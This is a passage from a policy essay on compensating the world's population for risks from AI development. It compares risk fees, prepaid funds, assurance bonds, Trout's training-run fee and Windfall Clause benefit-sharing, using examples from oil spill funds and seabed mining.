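But the benefit has to reach the person who bears the risk. If the project is worth $600 to half the population and nothing to the other half, the average gain is still $300, yet half the people have received no compensation. Even when the benefit reaches her, if a slower and safer project would have brought her the same medicine, the developer cannot fairly count the medicine as payment for the extra risk.

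### The price of a risk to everyone

Economists price small risks of death with the value of a statistical life. If each of 10,000 people would accept an extra one in 10,000 chance of dying for $100, together they would accept $1 million for an average of one death. The table applies a value of $1 million to the world's population of 8.2 billion. World output in 2025 was a little under $120 trillion.

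| Yearly risk of death | Owed to each person | Owed to everyone | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | $10 | $82 billion | 0.07% |
| 0.01% | $100 | $820 billion | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | $1,000 | $8.2 trillion | 7% |
| 1% | $10,000 | $82 trillion | 70% |

At 1%, one year's payment would slightly exceed everything the world produced in 2017, which Bostrom and colleagues put at $81 trillion.

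A value of $1 million is low by the standards of rich countries. With the $5 million that Johnson used in the collider case, a 1% risk would cost $410 trillion a year, more than three times world output. People in poor countries usually accept less money for the same danger because they have less. If payments followed that pattern, the girl in Azerbaijan would get much less than a Californian for the same risk of death, a disparity that equal payments would avoid.

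The method also becomes unreliable as the risk grows, because economists estimate these values from small risks. Someone who would accept $100 for a one in 10,000 chance of death would probably not accept $500,000 for a one in two chance. The sum also includes nothing for future generations, who would never exist if the disaster happened and whom nobody can pay now.

A developer that could spare $20 billion a year could pay for a yearly extinction risk of about one in 410,000. If the United States committed 1% of its output, about $300 billion a year, it could pay for a yearly risk of about one in 27,000. If the risk were higher, the payer would be judgment-proof, unable to pay for the risk as well as for the disaster itself. Inability to pay, which was supposed to justify charging in advance, can therefore also prevent payment in advance.

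Paying in advance still makes the problem much smaller. At $1 million a life, the bill for everyone's death would be $8.2 quadrillion, about 70 times world output, while the bill for a 0.01% risk is a ten-thousandth of that. Paying in advance also reveals an inability to pay while there is still time to act. If a company cannot afford to compensate people for the danger it creates, regulators can ask whether the project is worth the danger. They should not treat the shortfall as proof that it isn't, because the project may bring others benefits that the company doesn't charge for.

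Taxes are a poor way to fill the gap. Governments that raised the $82 trillion by taxing the same 8.2 billion people would only be giving them back their own money. The payment compensates people only if it comes from those who gain from the activity, so compensation is limited by what the activity earns or what its backers already own.

Setting the payment also requires estimating the probability of the harm, which McCarthy's guarantee made unnecessary. If one expert puts the yearly risk at 0.01% and another at 1%, the payments based on their estimates differ by more than $81 trillion. Insurers could settle such a dispute over ordinary accidents by counting past ones, but nobody can do that for extinction.

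### Why payment does not buy permission

Many people would say that no payment could make it acceptable to risk everyone's lives without their agreement. McCarthy accepts that no amount of good can justify some risks. Keating argues in *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm* that avoiding harm takes priority over providing benefits, and that only some kinds of gain can justify a significant risk of devastating injury. Cheaper entertainment presumably would not qualify, but a cure for a common fatal disease might.

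Nozick argues against letting people do whatever they like to one another as long as they pay compensation, and his reasons apply with particular force here. People would live in fear of some acts even if they were sure of compensation, and no payment makes up for being killed. A person who paid only enough to cover the victim's loss would also keep all the gain from the act, whereas in a free bargain the victim could have held out for part of it.

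The $100 in the table is a guess at what people would accept if they could refuse. Someone who receives $100 for a risk that will continue regardless has not agreed to the risk. Even if 99% of the world's people did agree, 82 million would not. McCarthy excuses people from seeking consent when it would be unduly difficult, as it often is for small risks spread over very many people. This is reasonable for driving, but difficulty alone seems a poor reason not to seek consent to a risk of killing everyone.

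Compensation is still owed even though paying it does not entitle anyone to impose the risk. A thief owes the value of what he stole, although paying it beforehand would not have entitled him to take it. McCarthy likewise derives the duty to compensate from the infringement of a right, "permissible or not". Suppose a developer imposed a 0.01% yearly risk on the world for three years before a court stopped it. The developer would owe each person $300, or about $2.5 trillion in total, and paying would not entitle it to impose the risk for a fourth year.

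People who are stopped from doing something risky can also be owed compensation. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2020) summarizes his argument for a minimal state, in which a dominant protection agency may stop people from enforcing justice for themselves, because of the danger to others, but must compensate them. Nozick thinks a person with epilepsy who is forbidden to drive should be compensated too, since driving is an ordinary part of life and losing it is a real disadvantage. He does not think society owes anything to people it stops from playing Russian roulette on others. A ban on training the most dangerous AI models seems closer to the roulette case, because hardly anyone's ordinary life depends on training them.

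In practice, people may still come to treat the payment as permission. In a study published in 2000, Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini had day-care centres in Haifa introduce a small fine for parents who collected their children late. Late collections roughly doubled, apparently because parents felt they were buying extra time, and stayed high after the fine ended. Collecting a child late is very different from creating a risk of extinction, but a company that had paid every person on Earth $100 would cite the payment when regulators proposed to stop its work. The poorest people would also find the payment hardest to refuse, since $100 is 50 days' income for someone who lives on $2 a day. A government that wanted to keep compensation separate from permission could have its safety regulator decide whether the activity may go ahead without knowing what the company had paid.

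## Prepaid funds, fees and bonds

A government that wants people to pay for a danger before it does harm can collect the money in three main ways. A prepaid fund holds the contributions to pay future victims. A risk fee is a charge for running the risk, which the government keeps and can spend on anything. An assurance bond is a deposit that the payer gets back if no harm occurs and loses if it does.

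The plant in the earlier example has one chance in a thousand each year of doing $10 billion of damage. Its owner would pay a fee of $10 million a year or post a bond of $10 billion. A fund would save up the annual fees.

| | Repairs the harm | Deters the payer | Compensates for exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund | Up to what it holds | Only if contributions rise with the risk | No, since only victims receive money |
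| Fee | Not by itself | Yes, if it rises and falls with the risk | Only if the people at risk receive it |
| Bond | Up to its size | Yes, if the payer will be alive to miss it | No, since a harmless payer gets it back |

### Saving up for a rare disaster

If an activity has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $10 trillion loss, the fair fee is $10 billion a year. A fund that collects these fees and earns no return would need 1,000 years to reach $10 trillion, and after 50 years it would hold 5% of that.

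The time the fund takes to fill depends only on the probability of the disaster, so a fund for a rarer disaster stays nearly empty for longer. If p is the yearly chance of the disaster, the fund takes 1/p years to fill, which is also the average time until the disaster happens. A bigger loss does not lengthen this time, because the fee grows in proportion.

Investing the money helps a great deal. The table assumes the same $10 billion a year and different returns after inflation.

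| Yearly return | Share of the loss held after 50 years | Years until the fund is full | Chance that the disaster comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 1,000 | 63% |
| 2% | 8% | 154 | 14% |
| 4% | 15% | 95 | 9% |

A state could conceivably keep a fund going for 95 years. But a $10 trillion disaster would also reduce the value of the fund's investments. If those investments lost half their value, the 15% would fall to less than 8%.

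Governments also find it hard not to spend such money. From 1983, American nuclear utilities paid a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour towards a permanent storage site for their waste. The government put the money into its own bonds, never opened the site, and stopped charging in 2014 after losing in court. By then the fund held more than $30 billion, but the government would have to tax or borrow to spend it, just as it would without the fund. A catastrophe fund held in the government's own bonds could pay out only if the government could still raise the money after the catastrophe.

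Ordinary insurers avoid the long wait because they cover many separate risks. A thousand plants, each with a 0.1% annual chance of a $1 billion accident, would together pay $1 billion a year, enough to cover the one accident a year they average. Insurers cannot pool a unique danger to the whole world this way because there are no similar risks to combine it with.

The $10 billion fee can still give the payer a reason to reduce the risk. If a safety measure would halve the risk, it would also halve the fee, so the payer would spend up to $5 billion a year on it. This incentive does not depend on what happens to the money or on anyone surviving to claim it, so it applies even to the risk of extinction, for which a fund is useless.

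### Oil spills: a small float and a bill afterwards

The best-established international compensation funds cover oil spills from tankers, and they have mostly not built up reserves in advance. According to the IOPC Funds' *Explanatory note* (2025), the shipowner is strictly liable up to a limit that depends on the ship's size, and must insure against that liability. The 1992 Fund, which has 122 member states, pays when the owner is exempt, cannot pay, or is liable for less than the full damage. The owner and the Fund together pay up to 203 million SDR (about $270 million) per spill. A Supplementary Fund raises the total to about $1 billion in the 33 states that have joined it, but by April 2025 no spill had needed it.

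Companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of crude and heavy fuel oil by sea in a year pay in two stages (IOPC Funds, 2025). A small General Fund covers running costs and the first 4 million SDR for each incident. For 2025 the members levied £8 million for it, about half a penny per tonne of oil. If a spill costs more, the members set up a separate fund for it and bill the companies. After the *Marine Honour* spilled oil off Singapore in June 2024, the members asked for £30 million by March 2025 and another £15 million by March 2026 (IOPC Funds, 2025).

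Each company's share depends on the oil it received in the year before the spill, so it cannot avoid paying by leaving the business afterwards. Any surplus goes back to the companies. Those that paid £118 million after the *Erika* broke up off France in 1999 later got £51.2 million back. People who live on a coast that tankers pass receive nothing unless there is a spill or a grave and imminent threat of one. When there is such a threat, they can recover the cost of trying to prevent the damage.

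This works because spills are small compared with the oil trade. IOPC Funds (2017) put total compensation since 1978 at more than £770 million, for over 150 incidents. A single levy to raise $10 trillion from the 1.4 billion tonnes of oil that members received in 2024 would have to be about $6,900 a tonne, or roughly $940 a barrel. Much smaller disasters have exceeded the fund's limits. When the *Prestige* sank off Spain in 2002, victims could get at most about €172 million from the owner and the fund together, but Spanish courts later put the damage at around €1.6 billion.

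The levy also does little to deter spills. A refinery that hires only well-kept tankers pays as much per tonne as one that hires the cheapest. Shipowners have partly corrected this through voluntary agreements. One commits them to repay the 1992 Fund up to 20 million SDR for a spill from a small tanker. Comité Maritime International's *International Maritime Organization. The IOPC Funds* counts 7,814 ships in that agreement and describes a review of how the cost is divided. If either shipowners or oil companies have borne more than 60% of the cost, the two sides must adjust the split.

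### A fund for the deep seabed

The International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining for metals on the floor of the high seas under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, is drafting rules for an Environmental Compensation Fund. Its *Draft regulations on exploitation of Mineral resources in the Area* (2026) would require each miner to make one payment into the fund, before production or before any work starts, and then pay a yearly levy.

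The fund would fill a gap in liability. Every private miner needs a state to sponsor it, but, as under the no-harm rule, that state owes nothing for damage if it took all the measures required of it. If the miner then cannot pay in full, no one else is liable for the rest. The draft would therefore let the fund pay when the miner has not met its liability in full, victims have no other way to collect from the miner, and the sponsoring state is not liable.

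The draft leaves the fund's minimum size and the amount of each payment for later, so it is unknown whether the fund could pay much. Wang, Wang and Pan (2025), in *Optimization of the environmental compensation fund system for the area*, criticise an earlier draft for relying partly on donations and for not settling who may claim. The 2026 text still allows voluntary contributions. *Comments on the draft exploitation regulations* (2025) calls it "utterly bizarre" that a conservation charity might have to compensate people harmed by a mining company. The objection seems right, since money from third parties might repair damage but would give miners no reason to avoid it. The negotiators who drafted the fund's rules also left wider liability questions for later, according to the International Seabed Authority's *Report of the Friends of the President Group* (2026).

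No such fund exists yet. States were still negotiating the mining rules in July 2026, and 46 countries wanted a moratorium or a pause, according to *Summary of the Thirty-first Annual Session of the International Seabed Authority* (Tsioumanis, Davenport and Ovalle, 2026). The Authority's council then decided against an extra meeting in October, Mongabay reports in *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026).

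Miners may also be able to stay outside the system. In 2025 The Metals Company announced that its American subsidiary would seek permission to mine under the law of the United States, which has not joined the Convention. The planned fund covers only damage from mining under the Authority's own contracts, so it would not collect money from such a company or compensate its victims. A fund for AI would have the same problem if a leading developer's home country did not take part.

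### Bonds that come back if nothing goes wrong

*A flexible assurance bonding system for improved environmental management* (Costanza and Perrings, 1990) proposed that firms doing something new and possibly dangerous should deposit enough money to cover the greatest damage they might plausibly cause. The money would earn interest in an account that the firm could not touch. To get it back, the firm would have to prove that the feared damage had not happened or would not happen. If damage did occur, the money would pay for repairs and compensate the victims.

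A deposit on a glass bottle is a small, familiar kind of bond. *An experimental analysis of the effectiveness of an environmental assurance bonding system* (Cornwell and Costanza, 1994) lists three American uses of bonds: wells that inject fluids underground, oil and gas leases on public land, and logging companies' use of public roads. The draft seabed rules would also require a bond. A miner would give a guarantee to cover the forecast cost of closing the site properly, and get it back once the Authority was satisfied with the work.

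Cornwell and Costanza tested the idea with a computer game in which volunteers ran a factory for 60 simulated years. They chose how much to produce and how much to spend on reducing waste. At first they paid for environmental damage after it happened, in amounts that varied at random. At some point between years 20 and 40, the game switched to a bond with yearly refunds. Players earned more profit per unit of waste under the bond. The bond came second, so practice may explain part of the improvement. Losing points in a game is also very different from losing a company.

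Evidence from real bonds is more useful. James Boyd reviewed American rules that make polluters show they can pay for future damage. He found that the rules could be better but had significantly improved cost recovery, deterrence and enforcement. Bonds address the usual judgment-proof problem directly, because a company cannot spend or hide money it has already handed over.

A bond has a clear advantage over a fee for a new technology because setting it requires only the size of the possible loss, while setting a fee also requires the probability. Perrings points out in *Environmental Bonds and the Incentive to Research* that when an activity has no precedents, nobody has a basis for working out the probabilities of its effects. A bond also gives the firm a reason to pay for research, since evidence that the worst case is milder than feared would get some of its money back.

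But a bond ties up far more money than a fee. Suppose a developer posts $10 billion in an account that earns 4%, instead of earning 8% by investing the money in its business. The bond costs it $400 million a year even if its work is harmless. If the yearly chance of losing the bond is 0.1%, the expected loss is only $10 million, so nearly all of the cost comes from tying up the money. To cover a $10 trillion loss, the developer would have to deposit nearly six times Anthropic's market value on its first day of trading.

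Another difficulty is proving that a bond should be returned. When a mine closes, an inspector can check the site, but an AI developer could hardly prove that a model would never do harm while copies of it were still running, so the developer might never get the bond back. In *Limits to Environmental Bonds*, Shogren, Herriges and Govindasamy look for further problems by drawing on research on employment, where workers sometimes post bonds with their employers. An employer can be tempted to invent a fault and keep the money, and a regulator short of funds might do the same.

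A bond does little more than a lawsuit to deter a developer from risking extinction, because the developer would lose its deposit only when it had lost everything else.

Catastrophe bonds are a different instrument, in which investors put up money, earn a high return, and lose some or all of their investment if a specified disaster happens. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* presents them as a way to bring more capital into insuring AI. They could help pay victims, but the whole market for them was worth only around $50 billion in the mid-2020s, half a percent of a $10 trillion loss.

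### Trout's fee on training runs

Trout's 2024 proposal is the most detailed scheme for charging AI developers in advance. Anyone training a model with more than a set amount of computing power would have to join a government indemnity programme, under which the state backs the developer's liability. The developer would pay a fee for each training run. Trout suggests basing the fee on effective compute, the number of computing operations adjusted for improvements in algorithms.

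A government agency would estimate how bad various disasters would be. For the probabilities, it would survey experts every year, including the developers themselves, with questions such as how likely a model of a given size is to cause a given disaster within a given time. The survey would pay for answers by a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which the psychologist Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert gives an answer and also predicts how the others will answer. The main part of the score for an answer is:

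ln(share who gave the answer / average share that people predicted)

Suppose 40% of the experts say that a risk is above 0.1%, but on average they had predicted that 25% would. Everyone who gave that answer scores ln(0.40/0.25), or about 0.47. The others score ln(0.60/0.75), or about –0.22. The method rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. People tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think, so an expert who believes the risk is above 0.1% will expect more people to agree than the average prediction suggests, and will therefore expect the honest answer to score best. This holds only if most of the other experts are honest too.

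Developers have a reason to lie, since a low estimate would cut their fees. Trout would make most respondents independent experts, fine anyone who colluded, and perhaps ignore a developer's own answers when setting its fee. Ignoring those answers would stop a developer from cutting its fee by understating its own risk, but the developer could still exaggerate its competitors' risk to raise their fees.

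Even if the truth serum method worked perfectly, it would reveal only what experts believe. If they all underestimate a danger for the same reason, the survey will reward them for the shared error. Asking many people does at least prevent a single official or company from choosing the number. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

The fee could also fail to reward safety. Trout criticises the old American indemnity fees for nuclear plants because they depended only on a plant's maximum power, so operators saved nothing by running a plant more safely. A fee based only on computing power would repeat this mistake. It would discourage large training runs, but a careful developer would pay the same as a reckless one with a model of equal size. Trout wants developers to be able to lower their fees by reducing the risk, which would require the survey to cover each developer's safeguards.

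The revenue would go to public programmes on AI, including safety research that developers help to choose. He recommends matching private contributions through quadratic financing, which gives a project the square of the sum of the square roots of its private contributions. If four developers each give $1 million, the project gets $16 million, $12 million of it from the government, but if one developer gives $4 million, the government adds nothing. The rule favours research that many developers find useful, which is sensible for knowledge that everyone can copy.

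A developer that has paid the fee for a training run may feel entitled to carry it out, and a rich developer may barely notice the fee. Anthropic's share offering raised enough to pay a $10 billion fee eight times. The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 1974 that a fixed limit tends to be better than a price when harm rises steeply with the amount of an activity, because a regulator setting a price may misjudge how much people will pay to continue. His argument applies especially to activities that could cause extinction. Researchers and officials whose pay comes from the fees would also lose income if training stopped. Trout does not intend the programme to replace regulation, and a regulator could still forbid a run even if the developer was willing to pay the fee.

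### Asking insurers for the size of the loss

Carpenter's August 2026 proposal would supply one of the numbers needed for such a fee. Each year since 2016, as part of its terrorism insurance programme, the US Treasury has described an imaginary attack in detail and asked insurers to estimate what they and the government would have to pay. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a cargo plane full of fuel into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. In an earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants cost more than $240 billion.

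Since 2017, all but the smallest insurers in the programme have had to take part, and more than 700 did so that year. The programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year. Carpenter and two co-authors suggest that a version for AI disasters, such as a financial collapse or the failure of vital infrastructure, would also expose weaknesses that governments could fix beforehand.

The exercise estimates the cost of a disaster but not its probability. If insurers put the loss at $10 trillion, the fair fee could be $1 billion or $100 billion, depending on whether the probability is 0.01% or 1%. Insurers would also tend to count only what their policies cover, which leaves out uninsured people, most foreigners and any loss large enough to end the insurance industry. Carpenter and his co-authors concede that an AI disaster could be global and set off other disasters, but they argue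 that nobody will know what insurers can estimate until someone asks them.

The terrorism programme may be a better model for AI than for other computer risks. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that the programme brought back cover that insurers had stopped offering, whereas insurers already sell policies against cyberattacks and mainly fear too many claims at once. With AI, insurers also fear too many claims at once, and many are now excluding it from their policies. Allen recommends that Congress prepare a federal backstop for catastrophic AI losses and that insurers first get better data on losses. An exercise like Carpenter's could provide some of that data.

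### When the people at risk live abroad

The oil spill funds compensate victims across borders. A fisherman whose nets are ruined in a member state can claim compensation regardless of the tanker's flag or who owned the oil. He can also sue in his own country's courts, so he does not face Missouri's difficulty in reaching a foreign defendant. States could write the same rules for an AI fund, which would then compensate victims of some smaller disasters across borders but would still pay nothing for exposure.

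Trout's programme would pay foreigners nothing for the risk they bear. His aim is to make developers careful, and the fee can do that no matter who receives it. But the recipient matters for premise 3, because paying the US Treasury does not settle a debt to a girl in Azerbaijan.

If the government divided a $10 billion annual fee equally among the world's 8.2 billion people, each would get about $1.20, and some $9.6 billion would leave the United States every year. Congress would be unlikely to agree to that, and delivering $1.20 to someone in a remote village could cost more than $1.20. Paying governments would be cheaper. Azerbaijan, with about ten million people, would receive some $12 million a year, which could run a few clinics, but the payment would not ensure that the girl's village got one.

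## A share of the gains as compensation

Benefit-sharing would give the people exposed to a risky activity part of its gains. The case for it in AI is that everyone bears the risk, so everyone should share in the gains. A fee of $10 billion a year comes to about $1.20 for each person on Earth, but there could be far more than that to divide if advanced AI succeeds.

Bostrom and colleagues apply that argument to the girl in Azerbaijan and to everyone else alive when someone builds a superintelligence. They also give two reasons for sharing that do not depend on the danger. First, nobody knows who will build superintelligence first, so most people would benefit from agreeing now to divide the gains, much as they benefit from insurance. Second, if AI makes the world much richer, being generous would cost little. With world output 50 to 75 times its 2017 level, 5% of it would give everyone $40,000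 a year.

### The Windfall Clause

The best-known plan for sharing the gains is a contract that AI companies would sign before they became enormously profitable. A company would promise to give away part of its profits if they ever reached roughly 1% of world output in a year, a level no company has achieved. Bostrom first proposed the idea, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Windfall Clause*, and *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) worked it out in detail.

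Their illustrative schedule works like income tax brackets. The middle column applies it to a world output of $120 trillion, about the level in 2025.

| Yearly profit before tax, as a share of world output | In dollars | Portion of the profit in this bracket that the company gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $120 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% |
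| Above 10% | Above $12 trillion | 50% |

In 2018, only the oil company Saudi Aramco earned enough to pass the first threshold. A few technology companies now earn about that much, but none is near the 20% bracket. In the worked example, a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion, and owes $488 billion, just under a tenth of its profit. That would be about $60 each if divided equally among today's 8.2 billion people.

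Compensation for risk plays only a small part in the proposal. O'Keefe and colleagues give four main reasons for it: to support people who lose their jobs, to reduce inequality, to smooth the transition to advanced AI, and to strengthen the norm that AI should benefit everyone. They bring up risk when answering the worry that the clause would discourage innovation. They reply, in part, that developers impose harms on the public, and that the clause would make developers bear some of the cost and compensate the people affected. They add in the conclusion that humanity "will have borne the risk".

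They also estimate that signing would have a present cost of about $649 million for a company with a 1% chance of owing $488 billion every year from 2060 onwards, at a discount rate of 10% a year. The low cost is meant to reassure companies, but it also means the promise is worth little to the people at risk. Spread over 8.2 billion people, $649 million is 8 cents each. At a discount rate of 3%, it would be about $5.70 each. By the earlier calculation, a 0.01% risk of death calls for $100 per person every year.

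No leading developer appears to have signed the clause. Its main successor is the Windfall Trust, a planned fund that the Future of Life Institute describes as one in which everyone born on Earth would hold a share. According to Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust*, the trust would pay a basic income to the poorest people first.

### Which proposals would pay foreigners

Recent proposals are either international or American. Most of the international ones have no funding. The American ones are closer to a source of funding, but they would pay Americans.

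*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) reviews ways to share the benefits of AI between countries. Rich countries or companies could share computing power and data, give access to AI systems, or hand over part of the proceeds through cash transfers, equity or a global development fund. The common motives are economic growth in poorer countries, technological independence, and the foreign policy aims of the countries that lead in AI, but not compensation for risk. Some forms of sharing could add to the risk, since wider access to powerful systems also spreads their dangerous capabilities.

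Another review, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), treats benefit-sharing as a way to persuade states to join a safety treaty. Persuading them might well make everyone safer, but a payment for joining is different from compensation. If Azerbaijan's government refused to sign, the girl would get nothing, although she would face the same danger as before.

In the United States the debate is about public ownership. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI companies and businesses that use AI. The fund could pay its returns "directly to citizens", according to the text quoted in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*.

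In June 2026 President Trump said that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI would donate shares and that Anthropic was staying out. A month later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was suggesting that leading AI companies each give 5% of their equity to American sovereign funds (Moon (2026), *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, citing the Financial Times). Senator Bernie Sanders wants 50%, which would create a federal portfolio of about $7 trillion, according to Cameron (2026), who opposes the idea in *Silicon Valley Socialism*. In one survey, 69% of Americans supported making AI companies hand half their stock to a public fund (Stanciuc (2026), *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*).

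| Proposal | What people would get | Would it pay foreigners? |
|---|---|---|
| Windfall Trust | A basic income from a global fund | Yes |
| International transfers reviewed by Dennis and colleagues | Cash, equity or development money | Yes |
| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund | Investment returns, perhaps paid directly | No, only citizens |
| Altman's 5% stake | Gains on shares held by American funds | Apparently not |
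| Sanders's 50% stake | Gains on a $7 trillion federal fund | Apparently not |

*US officials explore an AI dividend for American households* (Chen, 2026) reports that the officials exploring such stakes in June wanted to share the proceeds with the American public. A $7 trillion fund is worth about $20,000 per American, or about $850 per person if the whole world owned it. Under premise 3, those who impose a risk owe compensation to the people exposed, so an American fund would pay about 4% of the people developers owe.

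Public ownership may also make a government less willing to restrain AI companies at home. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that AI companies may be looking for insurance against regulation. The suspicion is reasonable because a government that owned half of an AI company would lose money whenever its own regulators stopped a training run.

### Cash now, shares now or profits later

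A developer ruined by a disaster it caused can't pay compensation afterwards. A share of future profit avoids this problem because it is due only in years when the developer has made a profit to pay it from.

For the same reason, it pays nothing in the cases where people most need help. The table compares it with cash and with company shares that people receive today.

| What happens | Cash now | Shares now | Share of future profit |
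|---|---|---|---|
| AI succeeds | People have the cash | Shares rise or pay dividends | Paid in full |
| The developer fails without hurting anyone | People have the cash | Shares are worth little | Nothing |
| A disaster kills millions and ruins the developer | People have the cash | Shares are worth little | Nothing |
| A person dies before the profits arrive | She could spend it first | She could sell them first, if the rules allow | Nothing, unless her heirs inherit the claim |
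| Everyone dies | People could spend it first | People could sell them first, if the rules allow | Nothing |

About 60 million people die each year, so if the profits take 20 years to arrive, more than a billion people will have lived with the risk and died of ordinary causes without receiving anything. Most of them are already old. A profit share is also a poor substitute for insurance, because it pays people when the world has become richer and stops paying when a disaster has made them poorer.

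Shares held now are in between. Five per cent of Anthropic, at its value after the first day of trading, would be worth $87.5 billion, or about $11 for each person in the world. People could get some money before any disaster if they were allowed to sell their shares, although the price would fall if billions of them sold at once. If they could not sell, a disaster that destroyed nine-tenths of the company's value, as Fukushima did to TEPCO's, would leave each person with shares worth about $1.

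Even when AI succeeds, the profit may be too small to make up for the danger. Let p be the risk of everyone's death, V the value of one life, N the number of people and W the developer's total profit if all goes well. The profit share that compensates people in advance, on average, is:

s = p · V · N / ((1 − p) · W)

If each life is valued at $1 million and the developer's total profit is $10 trillion, compensating everyone in the world for a 0.01% risk of death would take 8% of the profit, and a 0.1% risk would take 82%. Above about 0.12%, the entire profit would not be enough. The people at risk may also gain in other ways, such as from better medicine. And if AI multiplied world output fifty times, a modest share of the gains could compensate them for a much larger risk.

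### Whether sharing makes developers less careful

A developer that gives away part of its profit has less to lose from a disaster. Let x be its spending on safety, p(x) the chance of a disaster that leaves no profit, and s the share it gives away. On average it keeps:

(1 − p(x)) · (1 − s) · W − x

As in Shavell's model, it stops adding precautions when the last dollar saves it only a dollar:

−p′(x) · (1 − s) · W = 1

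Here −p′(x) is how much an extra dollar reduces the chance of disaster. As s rises, each precaution protects less of the developer's own money, so the developer stops adding precautions sooner. Suppose W is $10 trillion and spending x billion dollars cuts the chance of disaster to 1% divided by x.

| Share given away | Safety spending | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $10.0 billion | 0.100% |
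| 10% | $9.5 billion | 0.105% |
| 20% | $8.9 billion | 0.112% |
| 50% | $7.1 billion | 0.141% |

The changes in risk are tiny, but they apply to everyone's life. If the disaster is extinction and each life is valued at $1 million, moving from no sharing to a 20% share gives people about $2 trillion but adds about $970 billion of expected harm, so nearly half of the payment only makes up for the extra danger it creates.

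The remedy is to deduct safety spending before dividing the profit. The developer then keeps (1 − s) · [(1 − p(x)) · W − x], and the best x is $10 billion whatever the share. This assumes there is a profit to deduct from, which is nearly always true when disaster is this unlikely. The Windfall Clause would not do this reliably, because it counts each year's profit separately. Safety spending today would not reduce a payment due in 2060 unless the contract let the developer carry the cost forward. The deduction would also give companies a reason to label ordinary engineering as safety work.

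Deduction restores only the care that a selfish developer would have taken without profit sharing. In this example, a developer that also counted the value of everyone's lives would spend about $290 billion, and a profit share does not narrow the gap between the two levels of care.

### A race between developers

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, reach a more hopeful result, because in their model the main threat to safety is competition. They start from an earlier model of a technology race by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, with these assumptions:

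- Each company has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins.
- Safety slows a company down. Its speed is its capability minus its safety, and the fastest company wins the whole prize.
- A disaster leaves every company with nothing.
- Companies dislike losing to a rival. Their "enmity", e, measures how bad that is compared with a disaster, from 0 (no worse than winning) to 1 (just as bad as a disaster).

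When all the companies know one another's capabilities, the winner's chance of avoiding disaster is its lead in capability divided by the enmity, e, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, that chance is 40%.

Now suppose every company pledges a fraction τ of the prize to good causes. Let d be how bad a company considers that donation, again compared with a disaster. The pledge replaces e with:

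e · (1 − τ) / (1 − τd)

Losing hurts less because the winner keeps less and part of the prize goes to causes the losers may also like. If the companies pledge half the prize and d is 0.2, the winner's safety rises from 40% to 72%. The winner's expected payoff, including the value it sees in the donation, also rises from 0.40 to 0.65 of the prize, because its better chance of surviving to enjoy the prize outweighs the smaller share it keeps.

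In a typical race between two companies, both gain from pledging the entire prize as long as they consider the donation no more than 40% as bad as a disaster. The companies gain more from the pledge when the race is more dangerous. Once they learn who is ahead, they usually still prefer to keep the pledge.

The two models give different results because safety costs money in one and slows developers down in the other. The race model has no safety spending for the pledge to discourage. For real developers, safety both costs money and slows them down, so a pledge would make them less eager to win and also less willing to spend on safety. Which effect is larger depends on how closely matched the rivals are.

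The pledge also has to be large. *The Windfall Clause* proposes a schedule under which a very profitable company gives away about a tenth of its profit. With the numbers above, that would raise the winner's safety only from 40% to 44%. In the version that Bova and colleagues study, the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so a single holdout in America or China would block it.

### Whether the payment counts as compensation for risk

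A profit share depends on how much a developer earns, not on how much danger it creates. Two developers with equal profits owe the same, even if one took a hundred times the risk. If ten companies race and one wins, the nine losers pay nothing, although each endangered everyone. All ten would pay if the fees varied with risk instead. A contract could set a higher share for a more dangerous developer, but someone would then have to estimate the danger, and one attraction of profit sharing is that it avoids that estimate.

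People might be entitled to a share of the gains even if they are owed no compensation. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from transformative technologies. They contrast two inventions. The Chamberlens, a family of London surgeons, developed obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for generations while women and babies died. Volvo let other carmakers use its three-point seat belt from 1959 without paying royalties. The case for sharing rests on human rights, the duty to do good, the luck of where a person is born, the common stock of knowledge behind every invention, and injustice in the world economy, none of which depends on anyone having imposed a risk.

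If the girl in Azerbaijan already has a claim to $60 on such grounds, paying her $60 settles that claim but does not compensate her for the risk, just as an employer who pays an injured worker's overdue wages has not compensated the injury. A developer could reply that the payment does leave her better off, because without its project there would be no AI and no $60. As with the medicine in the earlier example, that reply fails if a safer project would have brought her the same gain, which is plausible when the danger comes from haste.

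The overlap may be only partial. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that the claim based on human rights weakens as people's basic needs are met. Payments beyond what those needs require are easier to count as compensation for risk, though some of their other arguments may still apply.

### Promises that may not last

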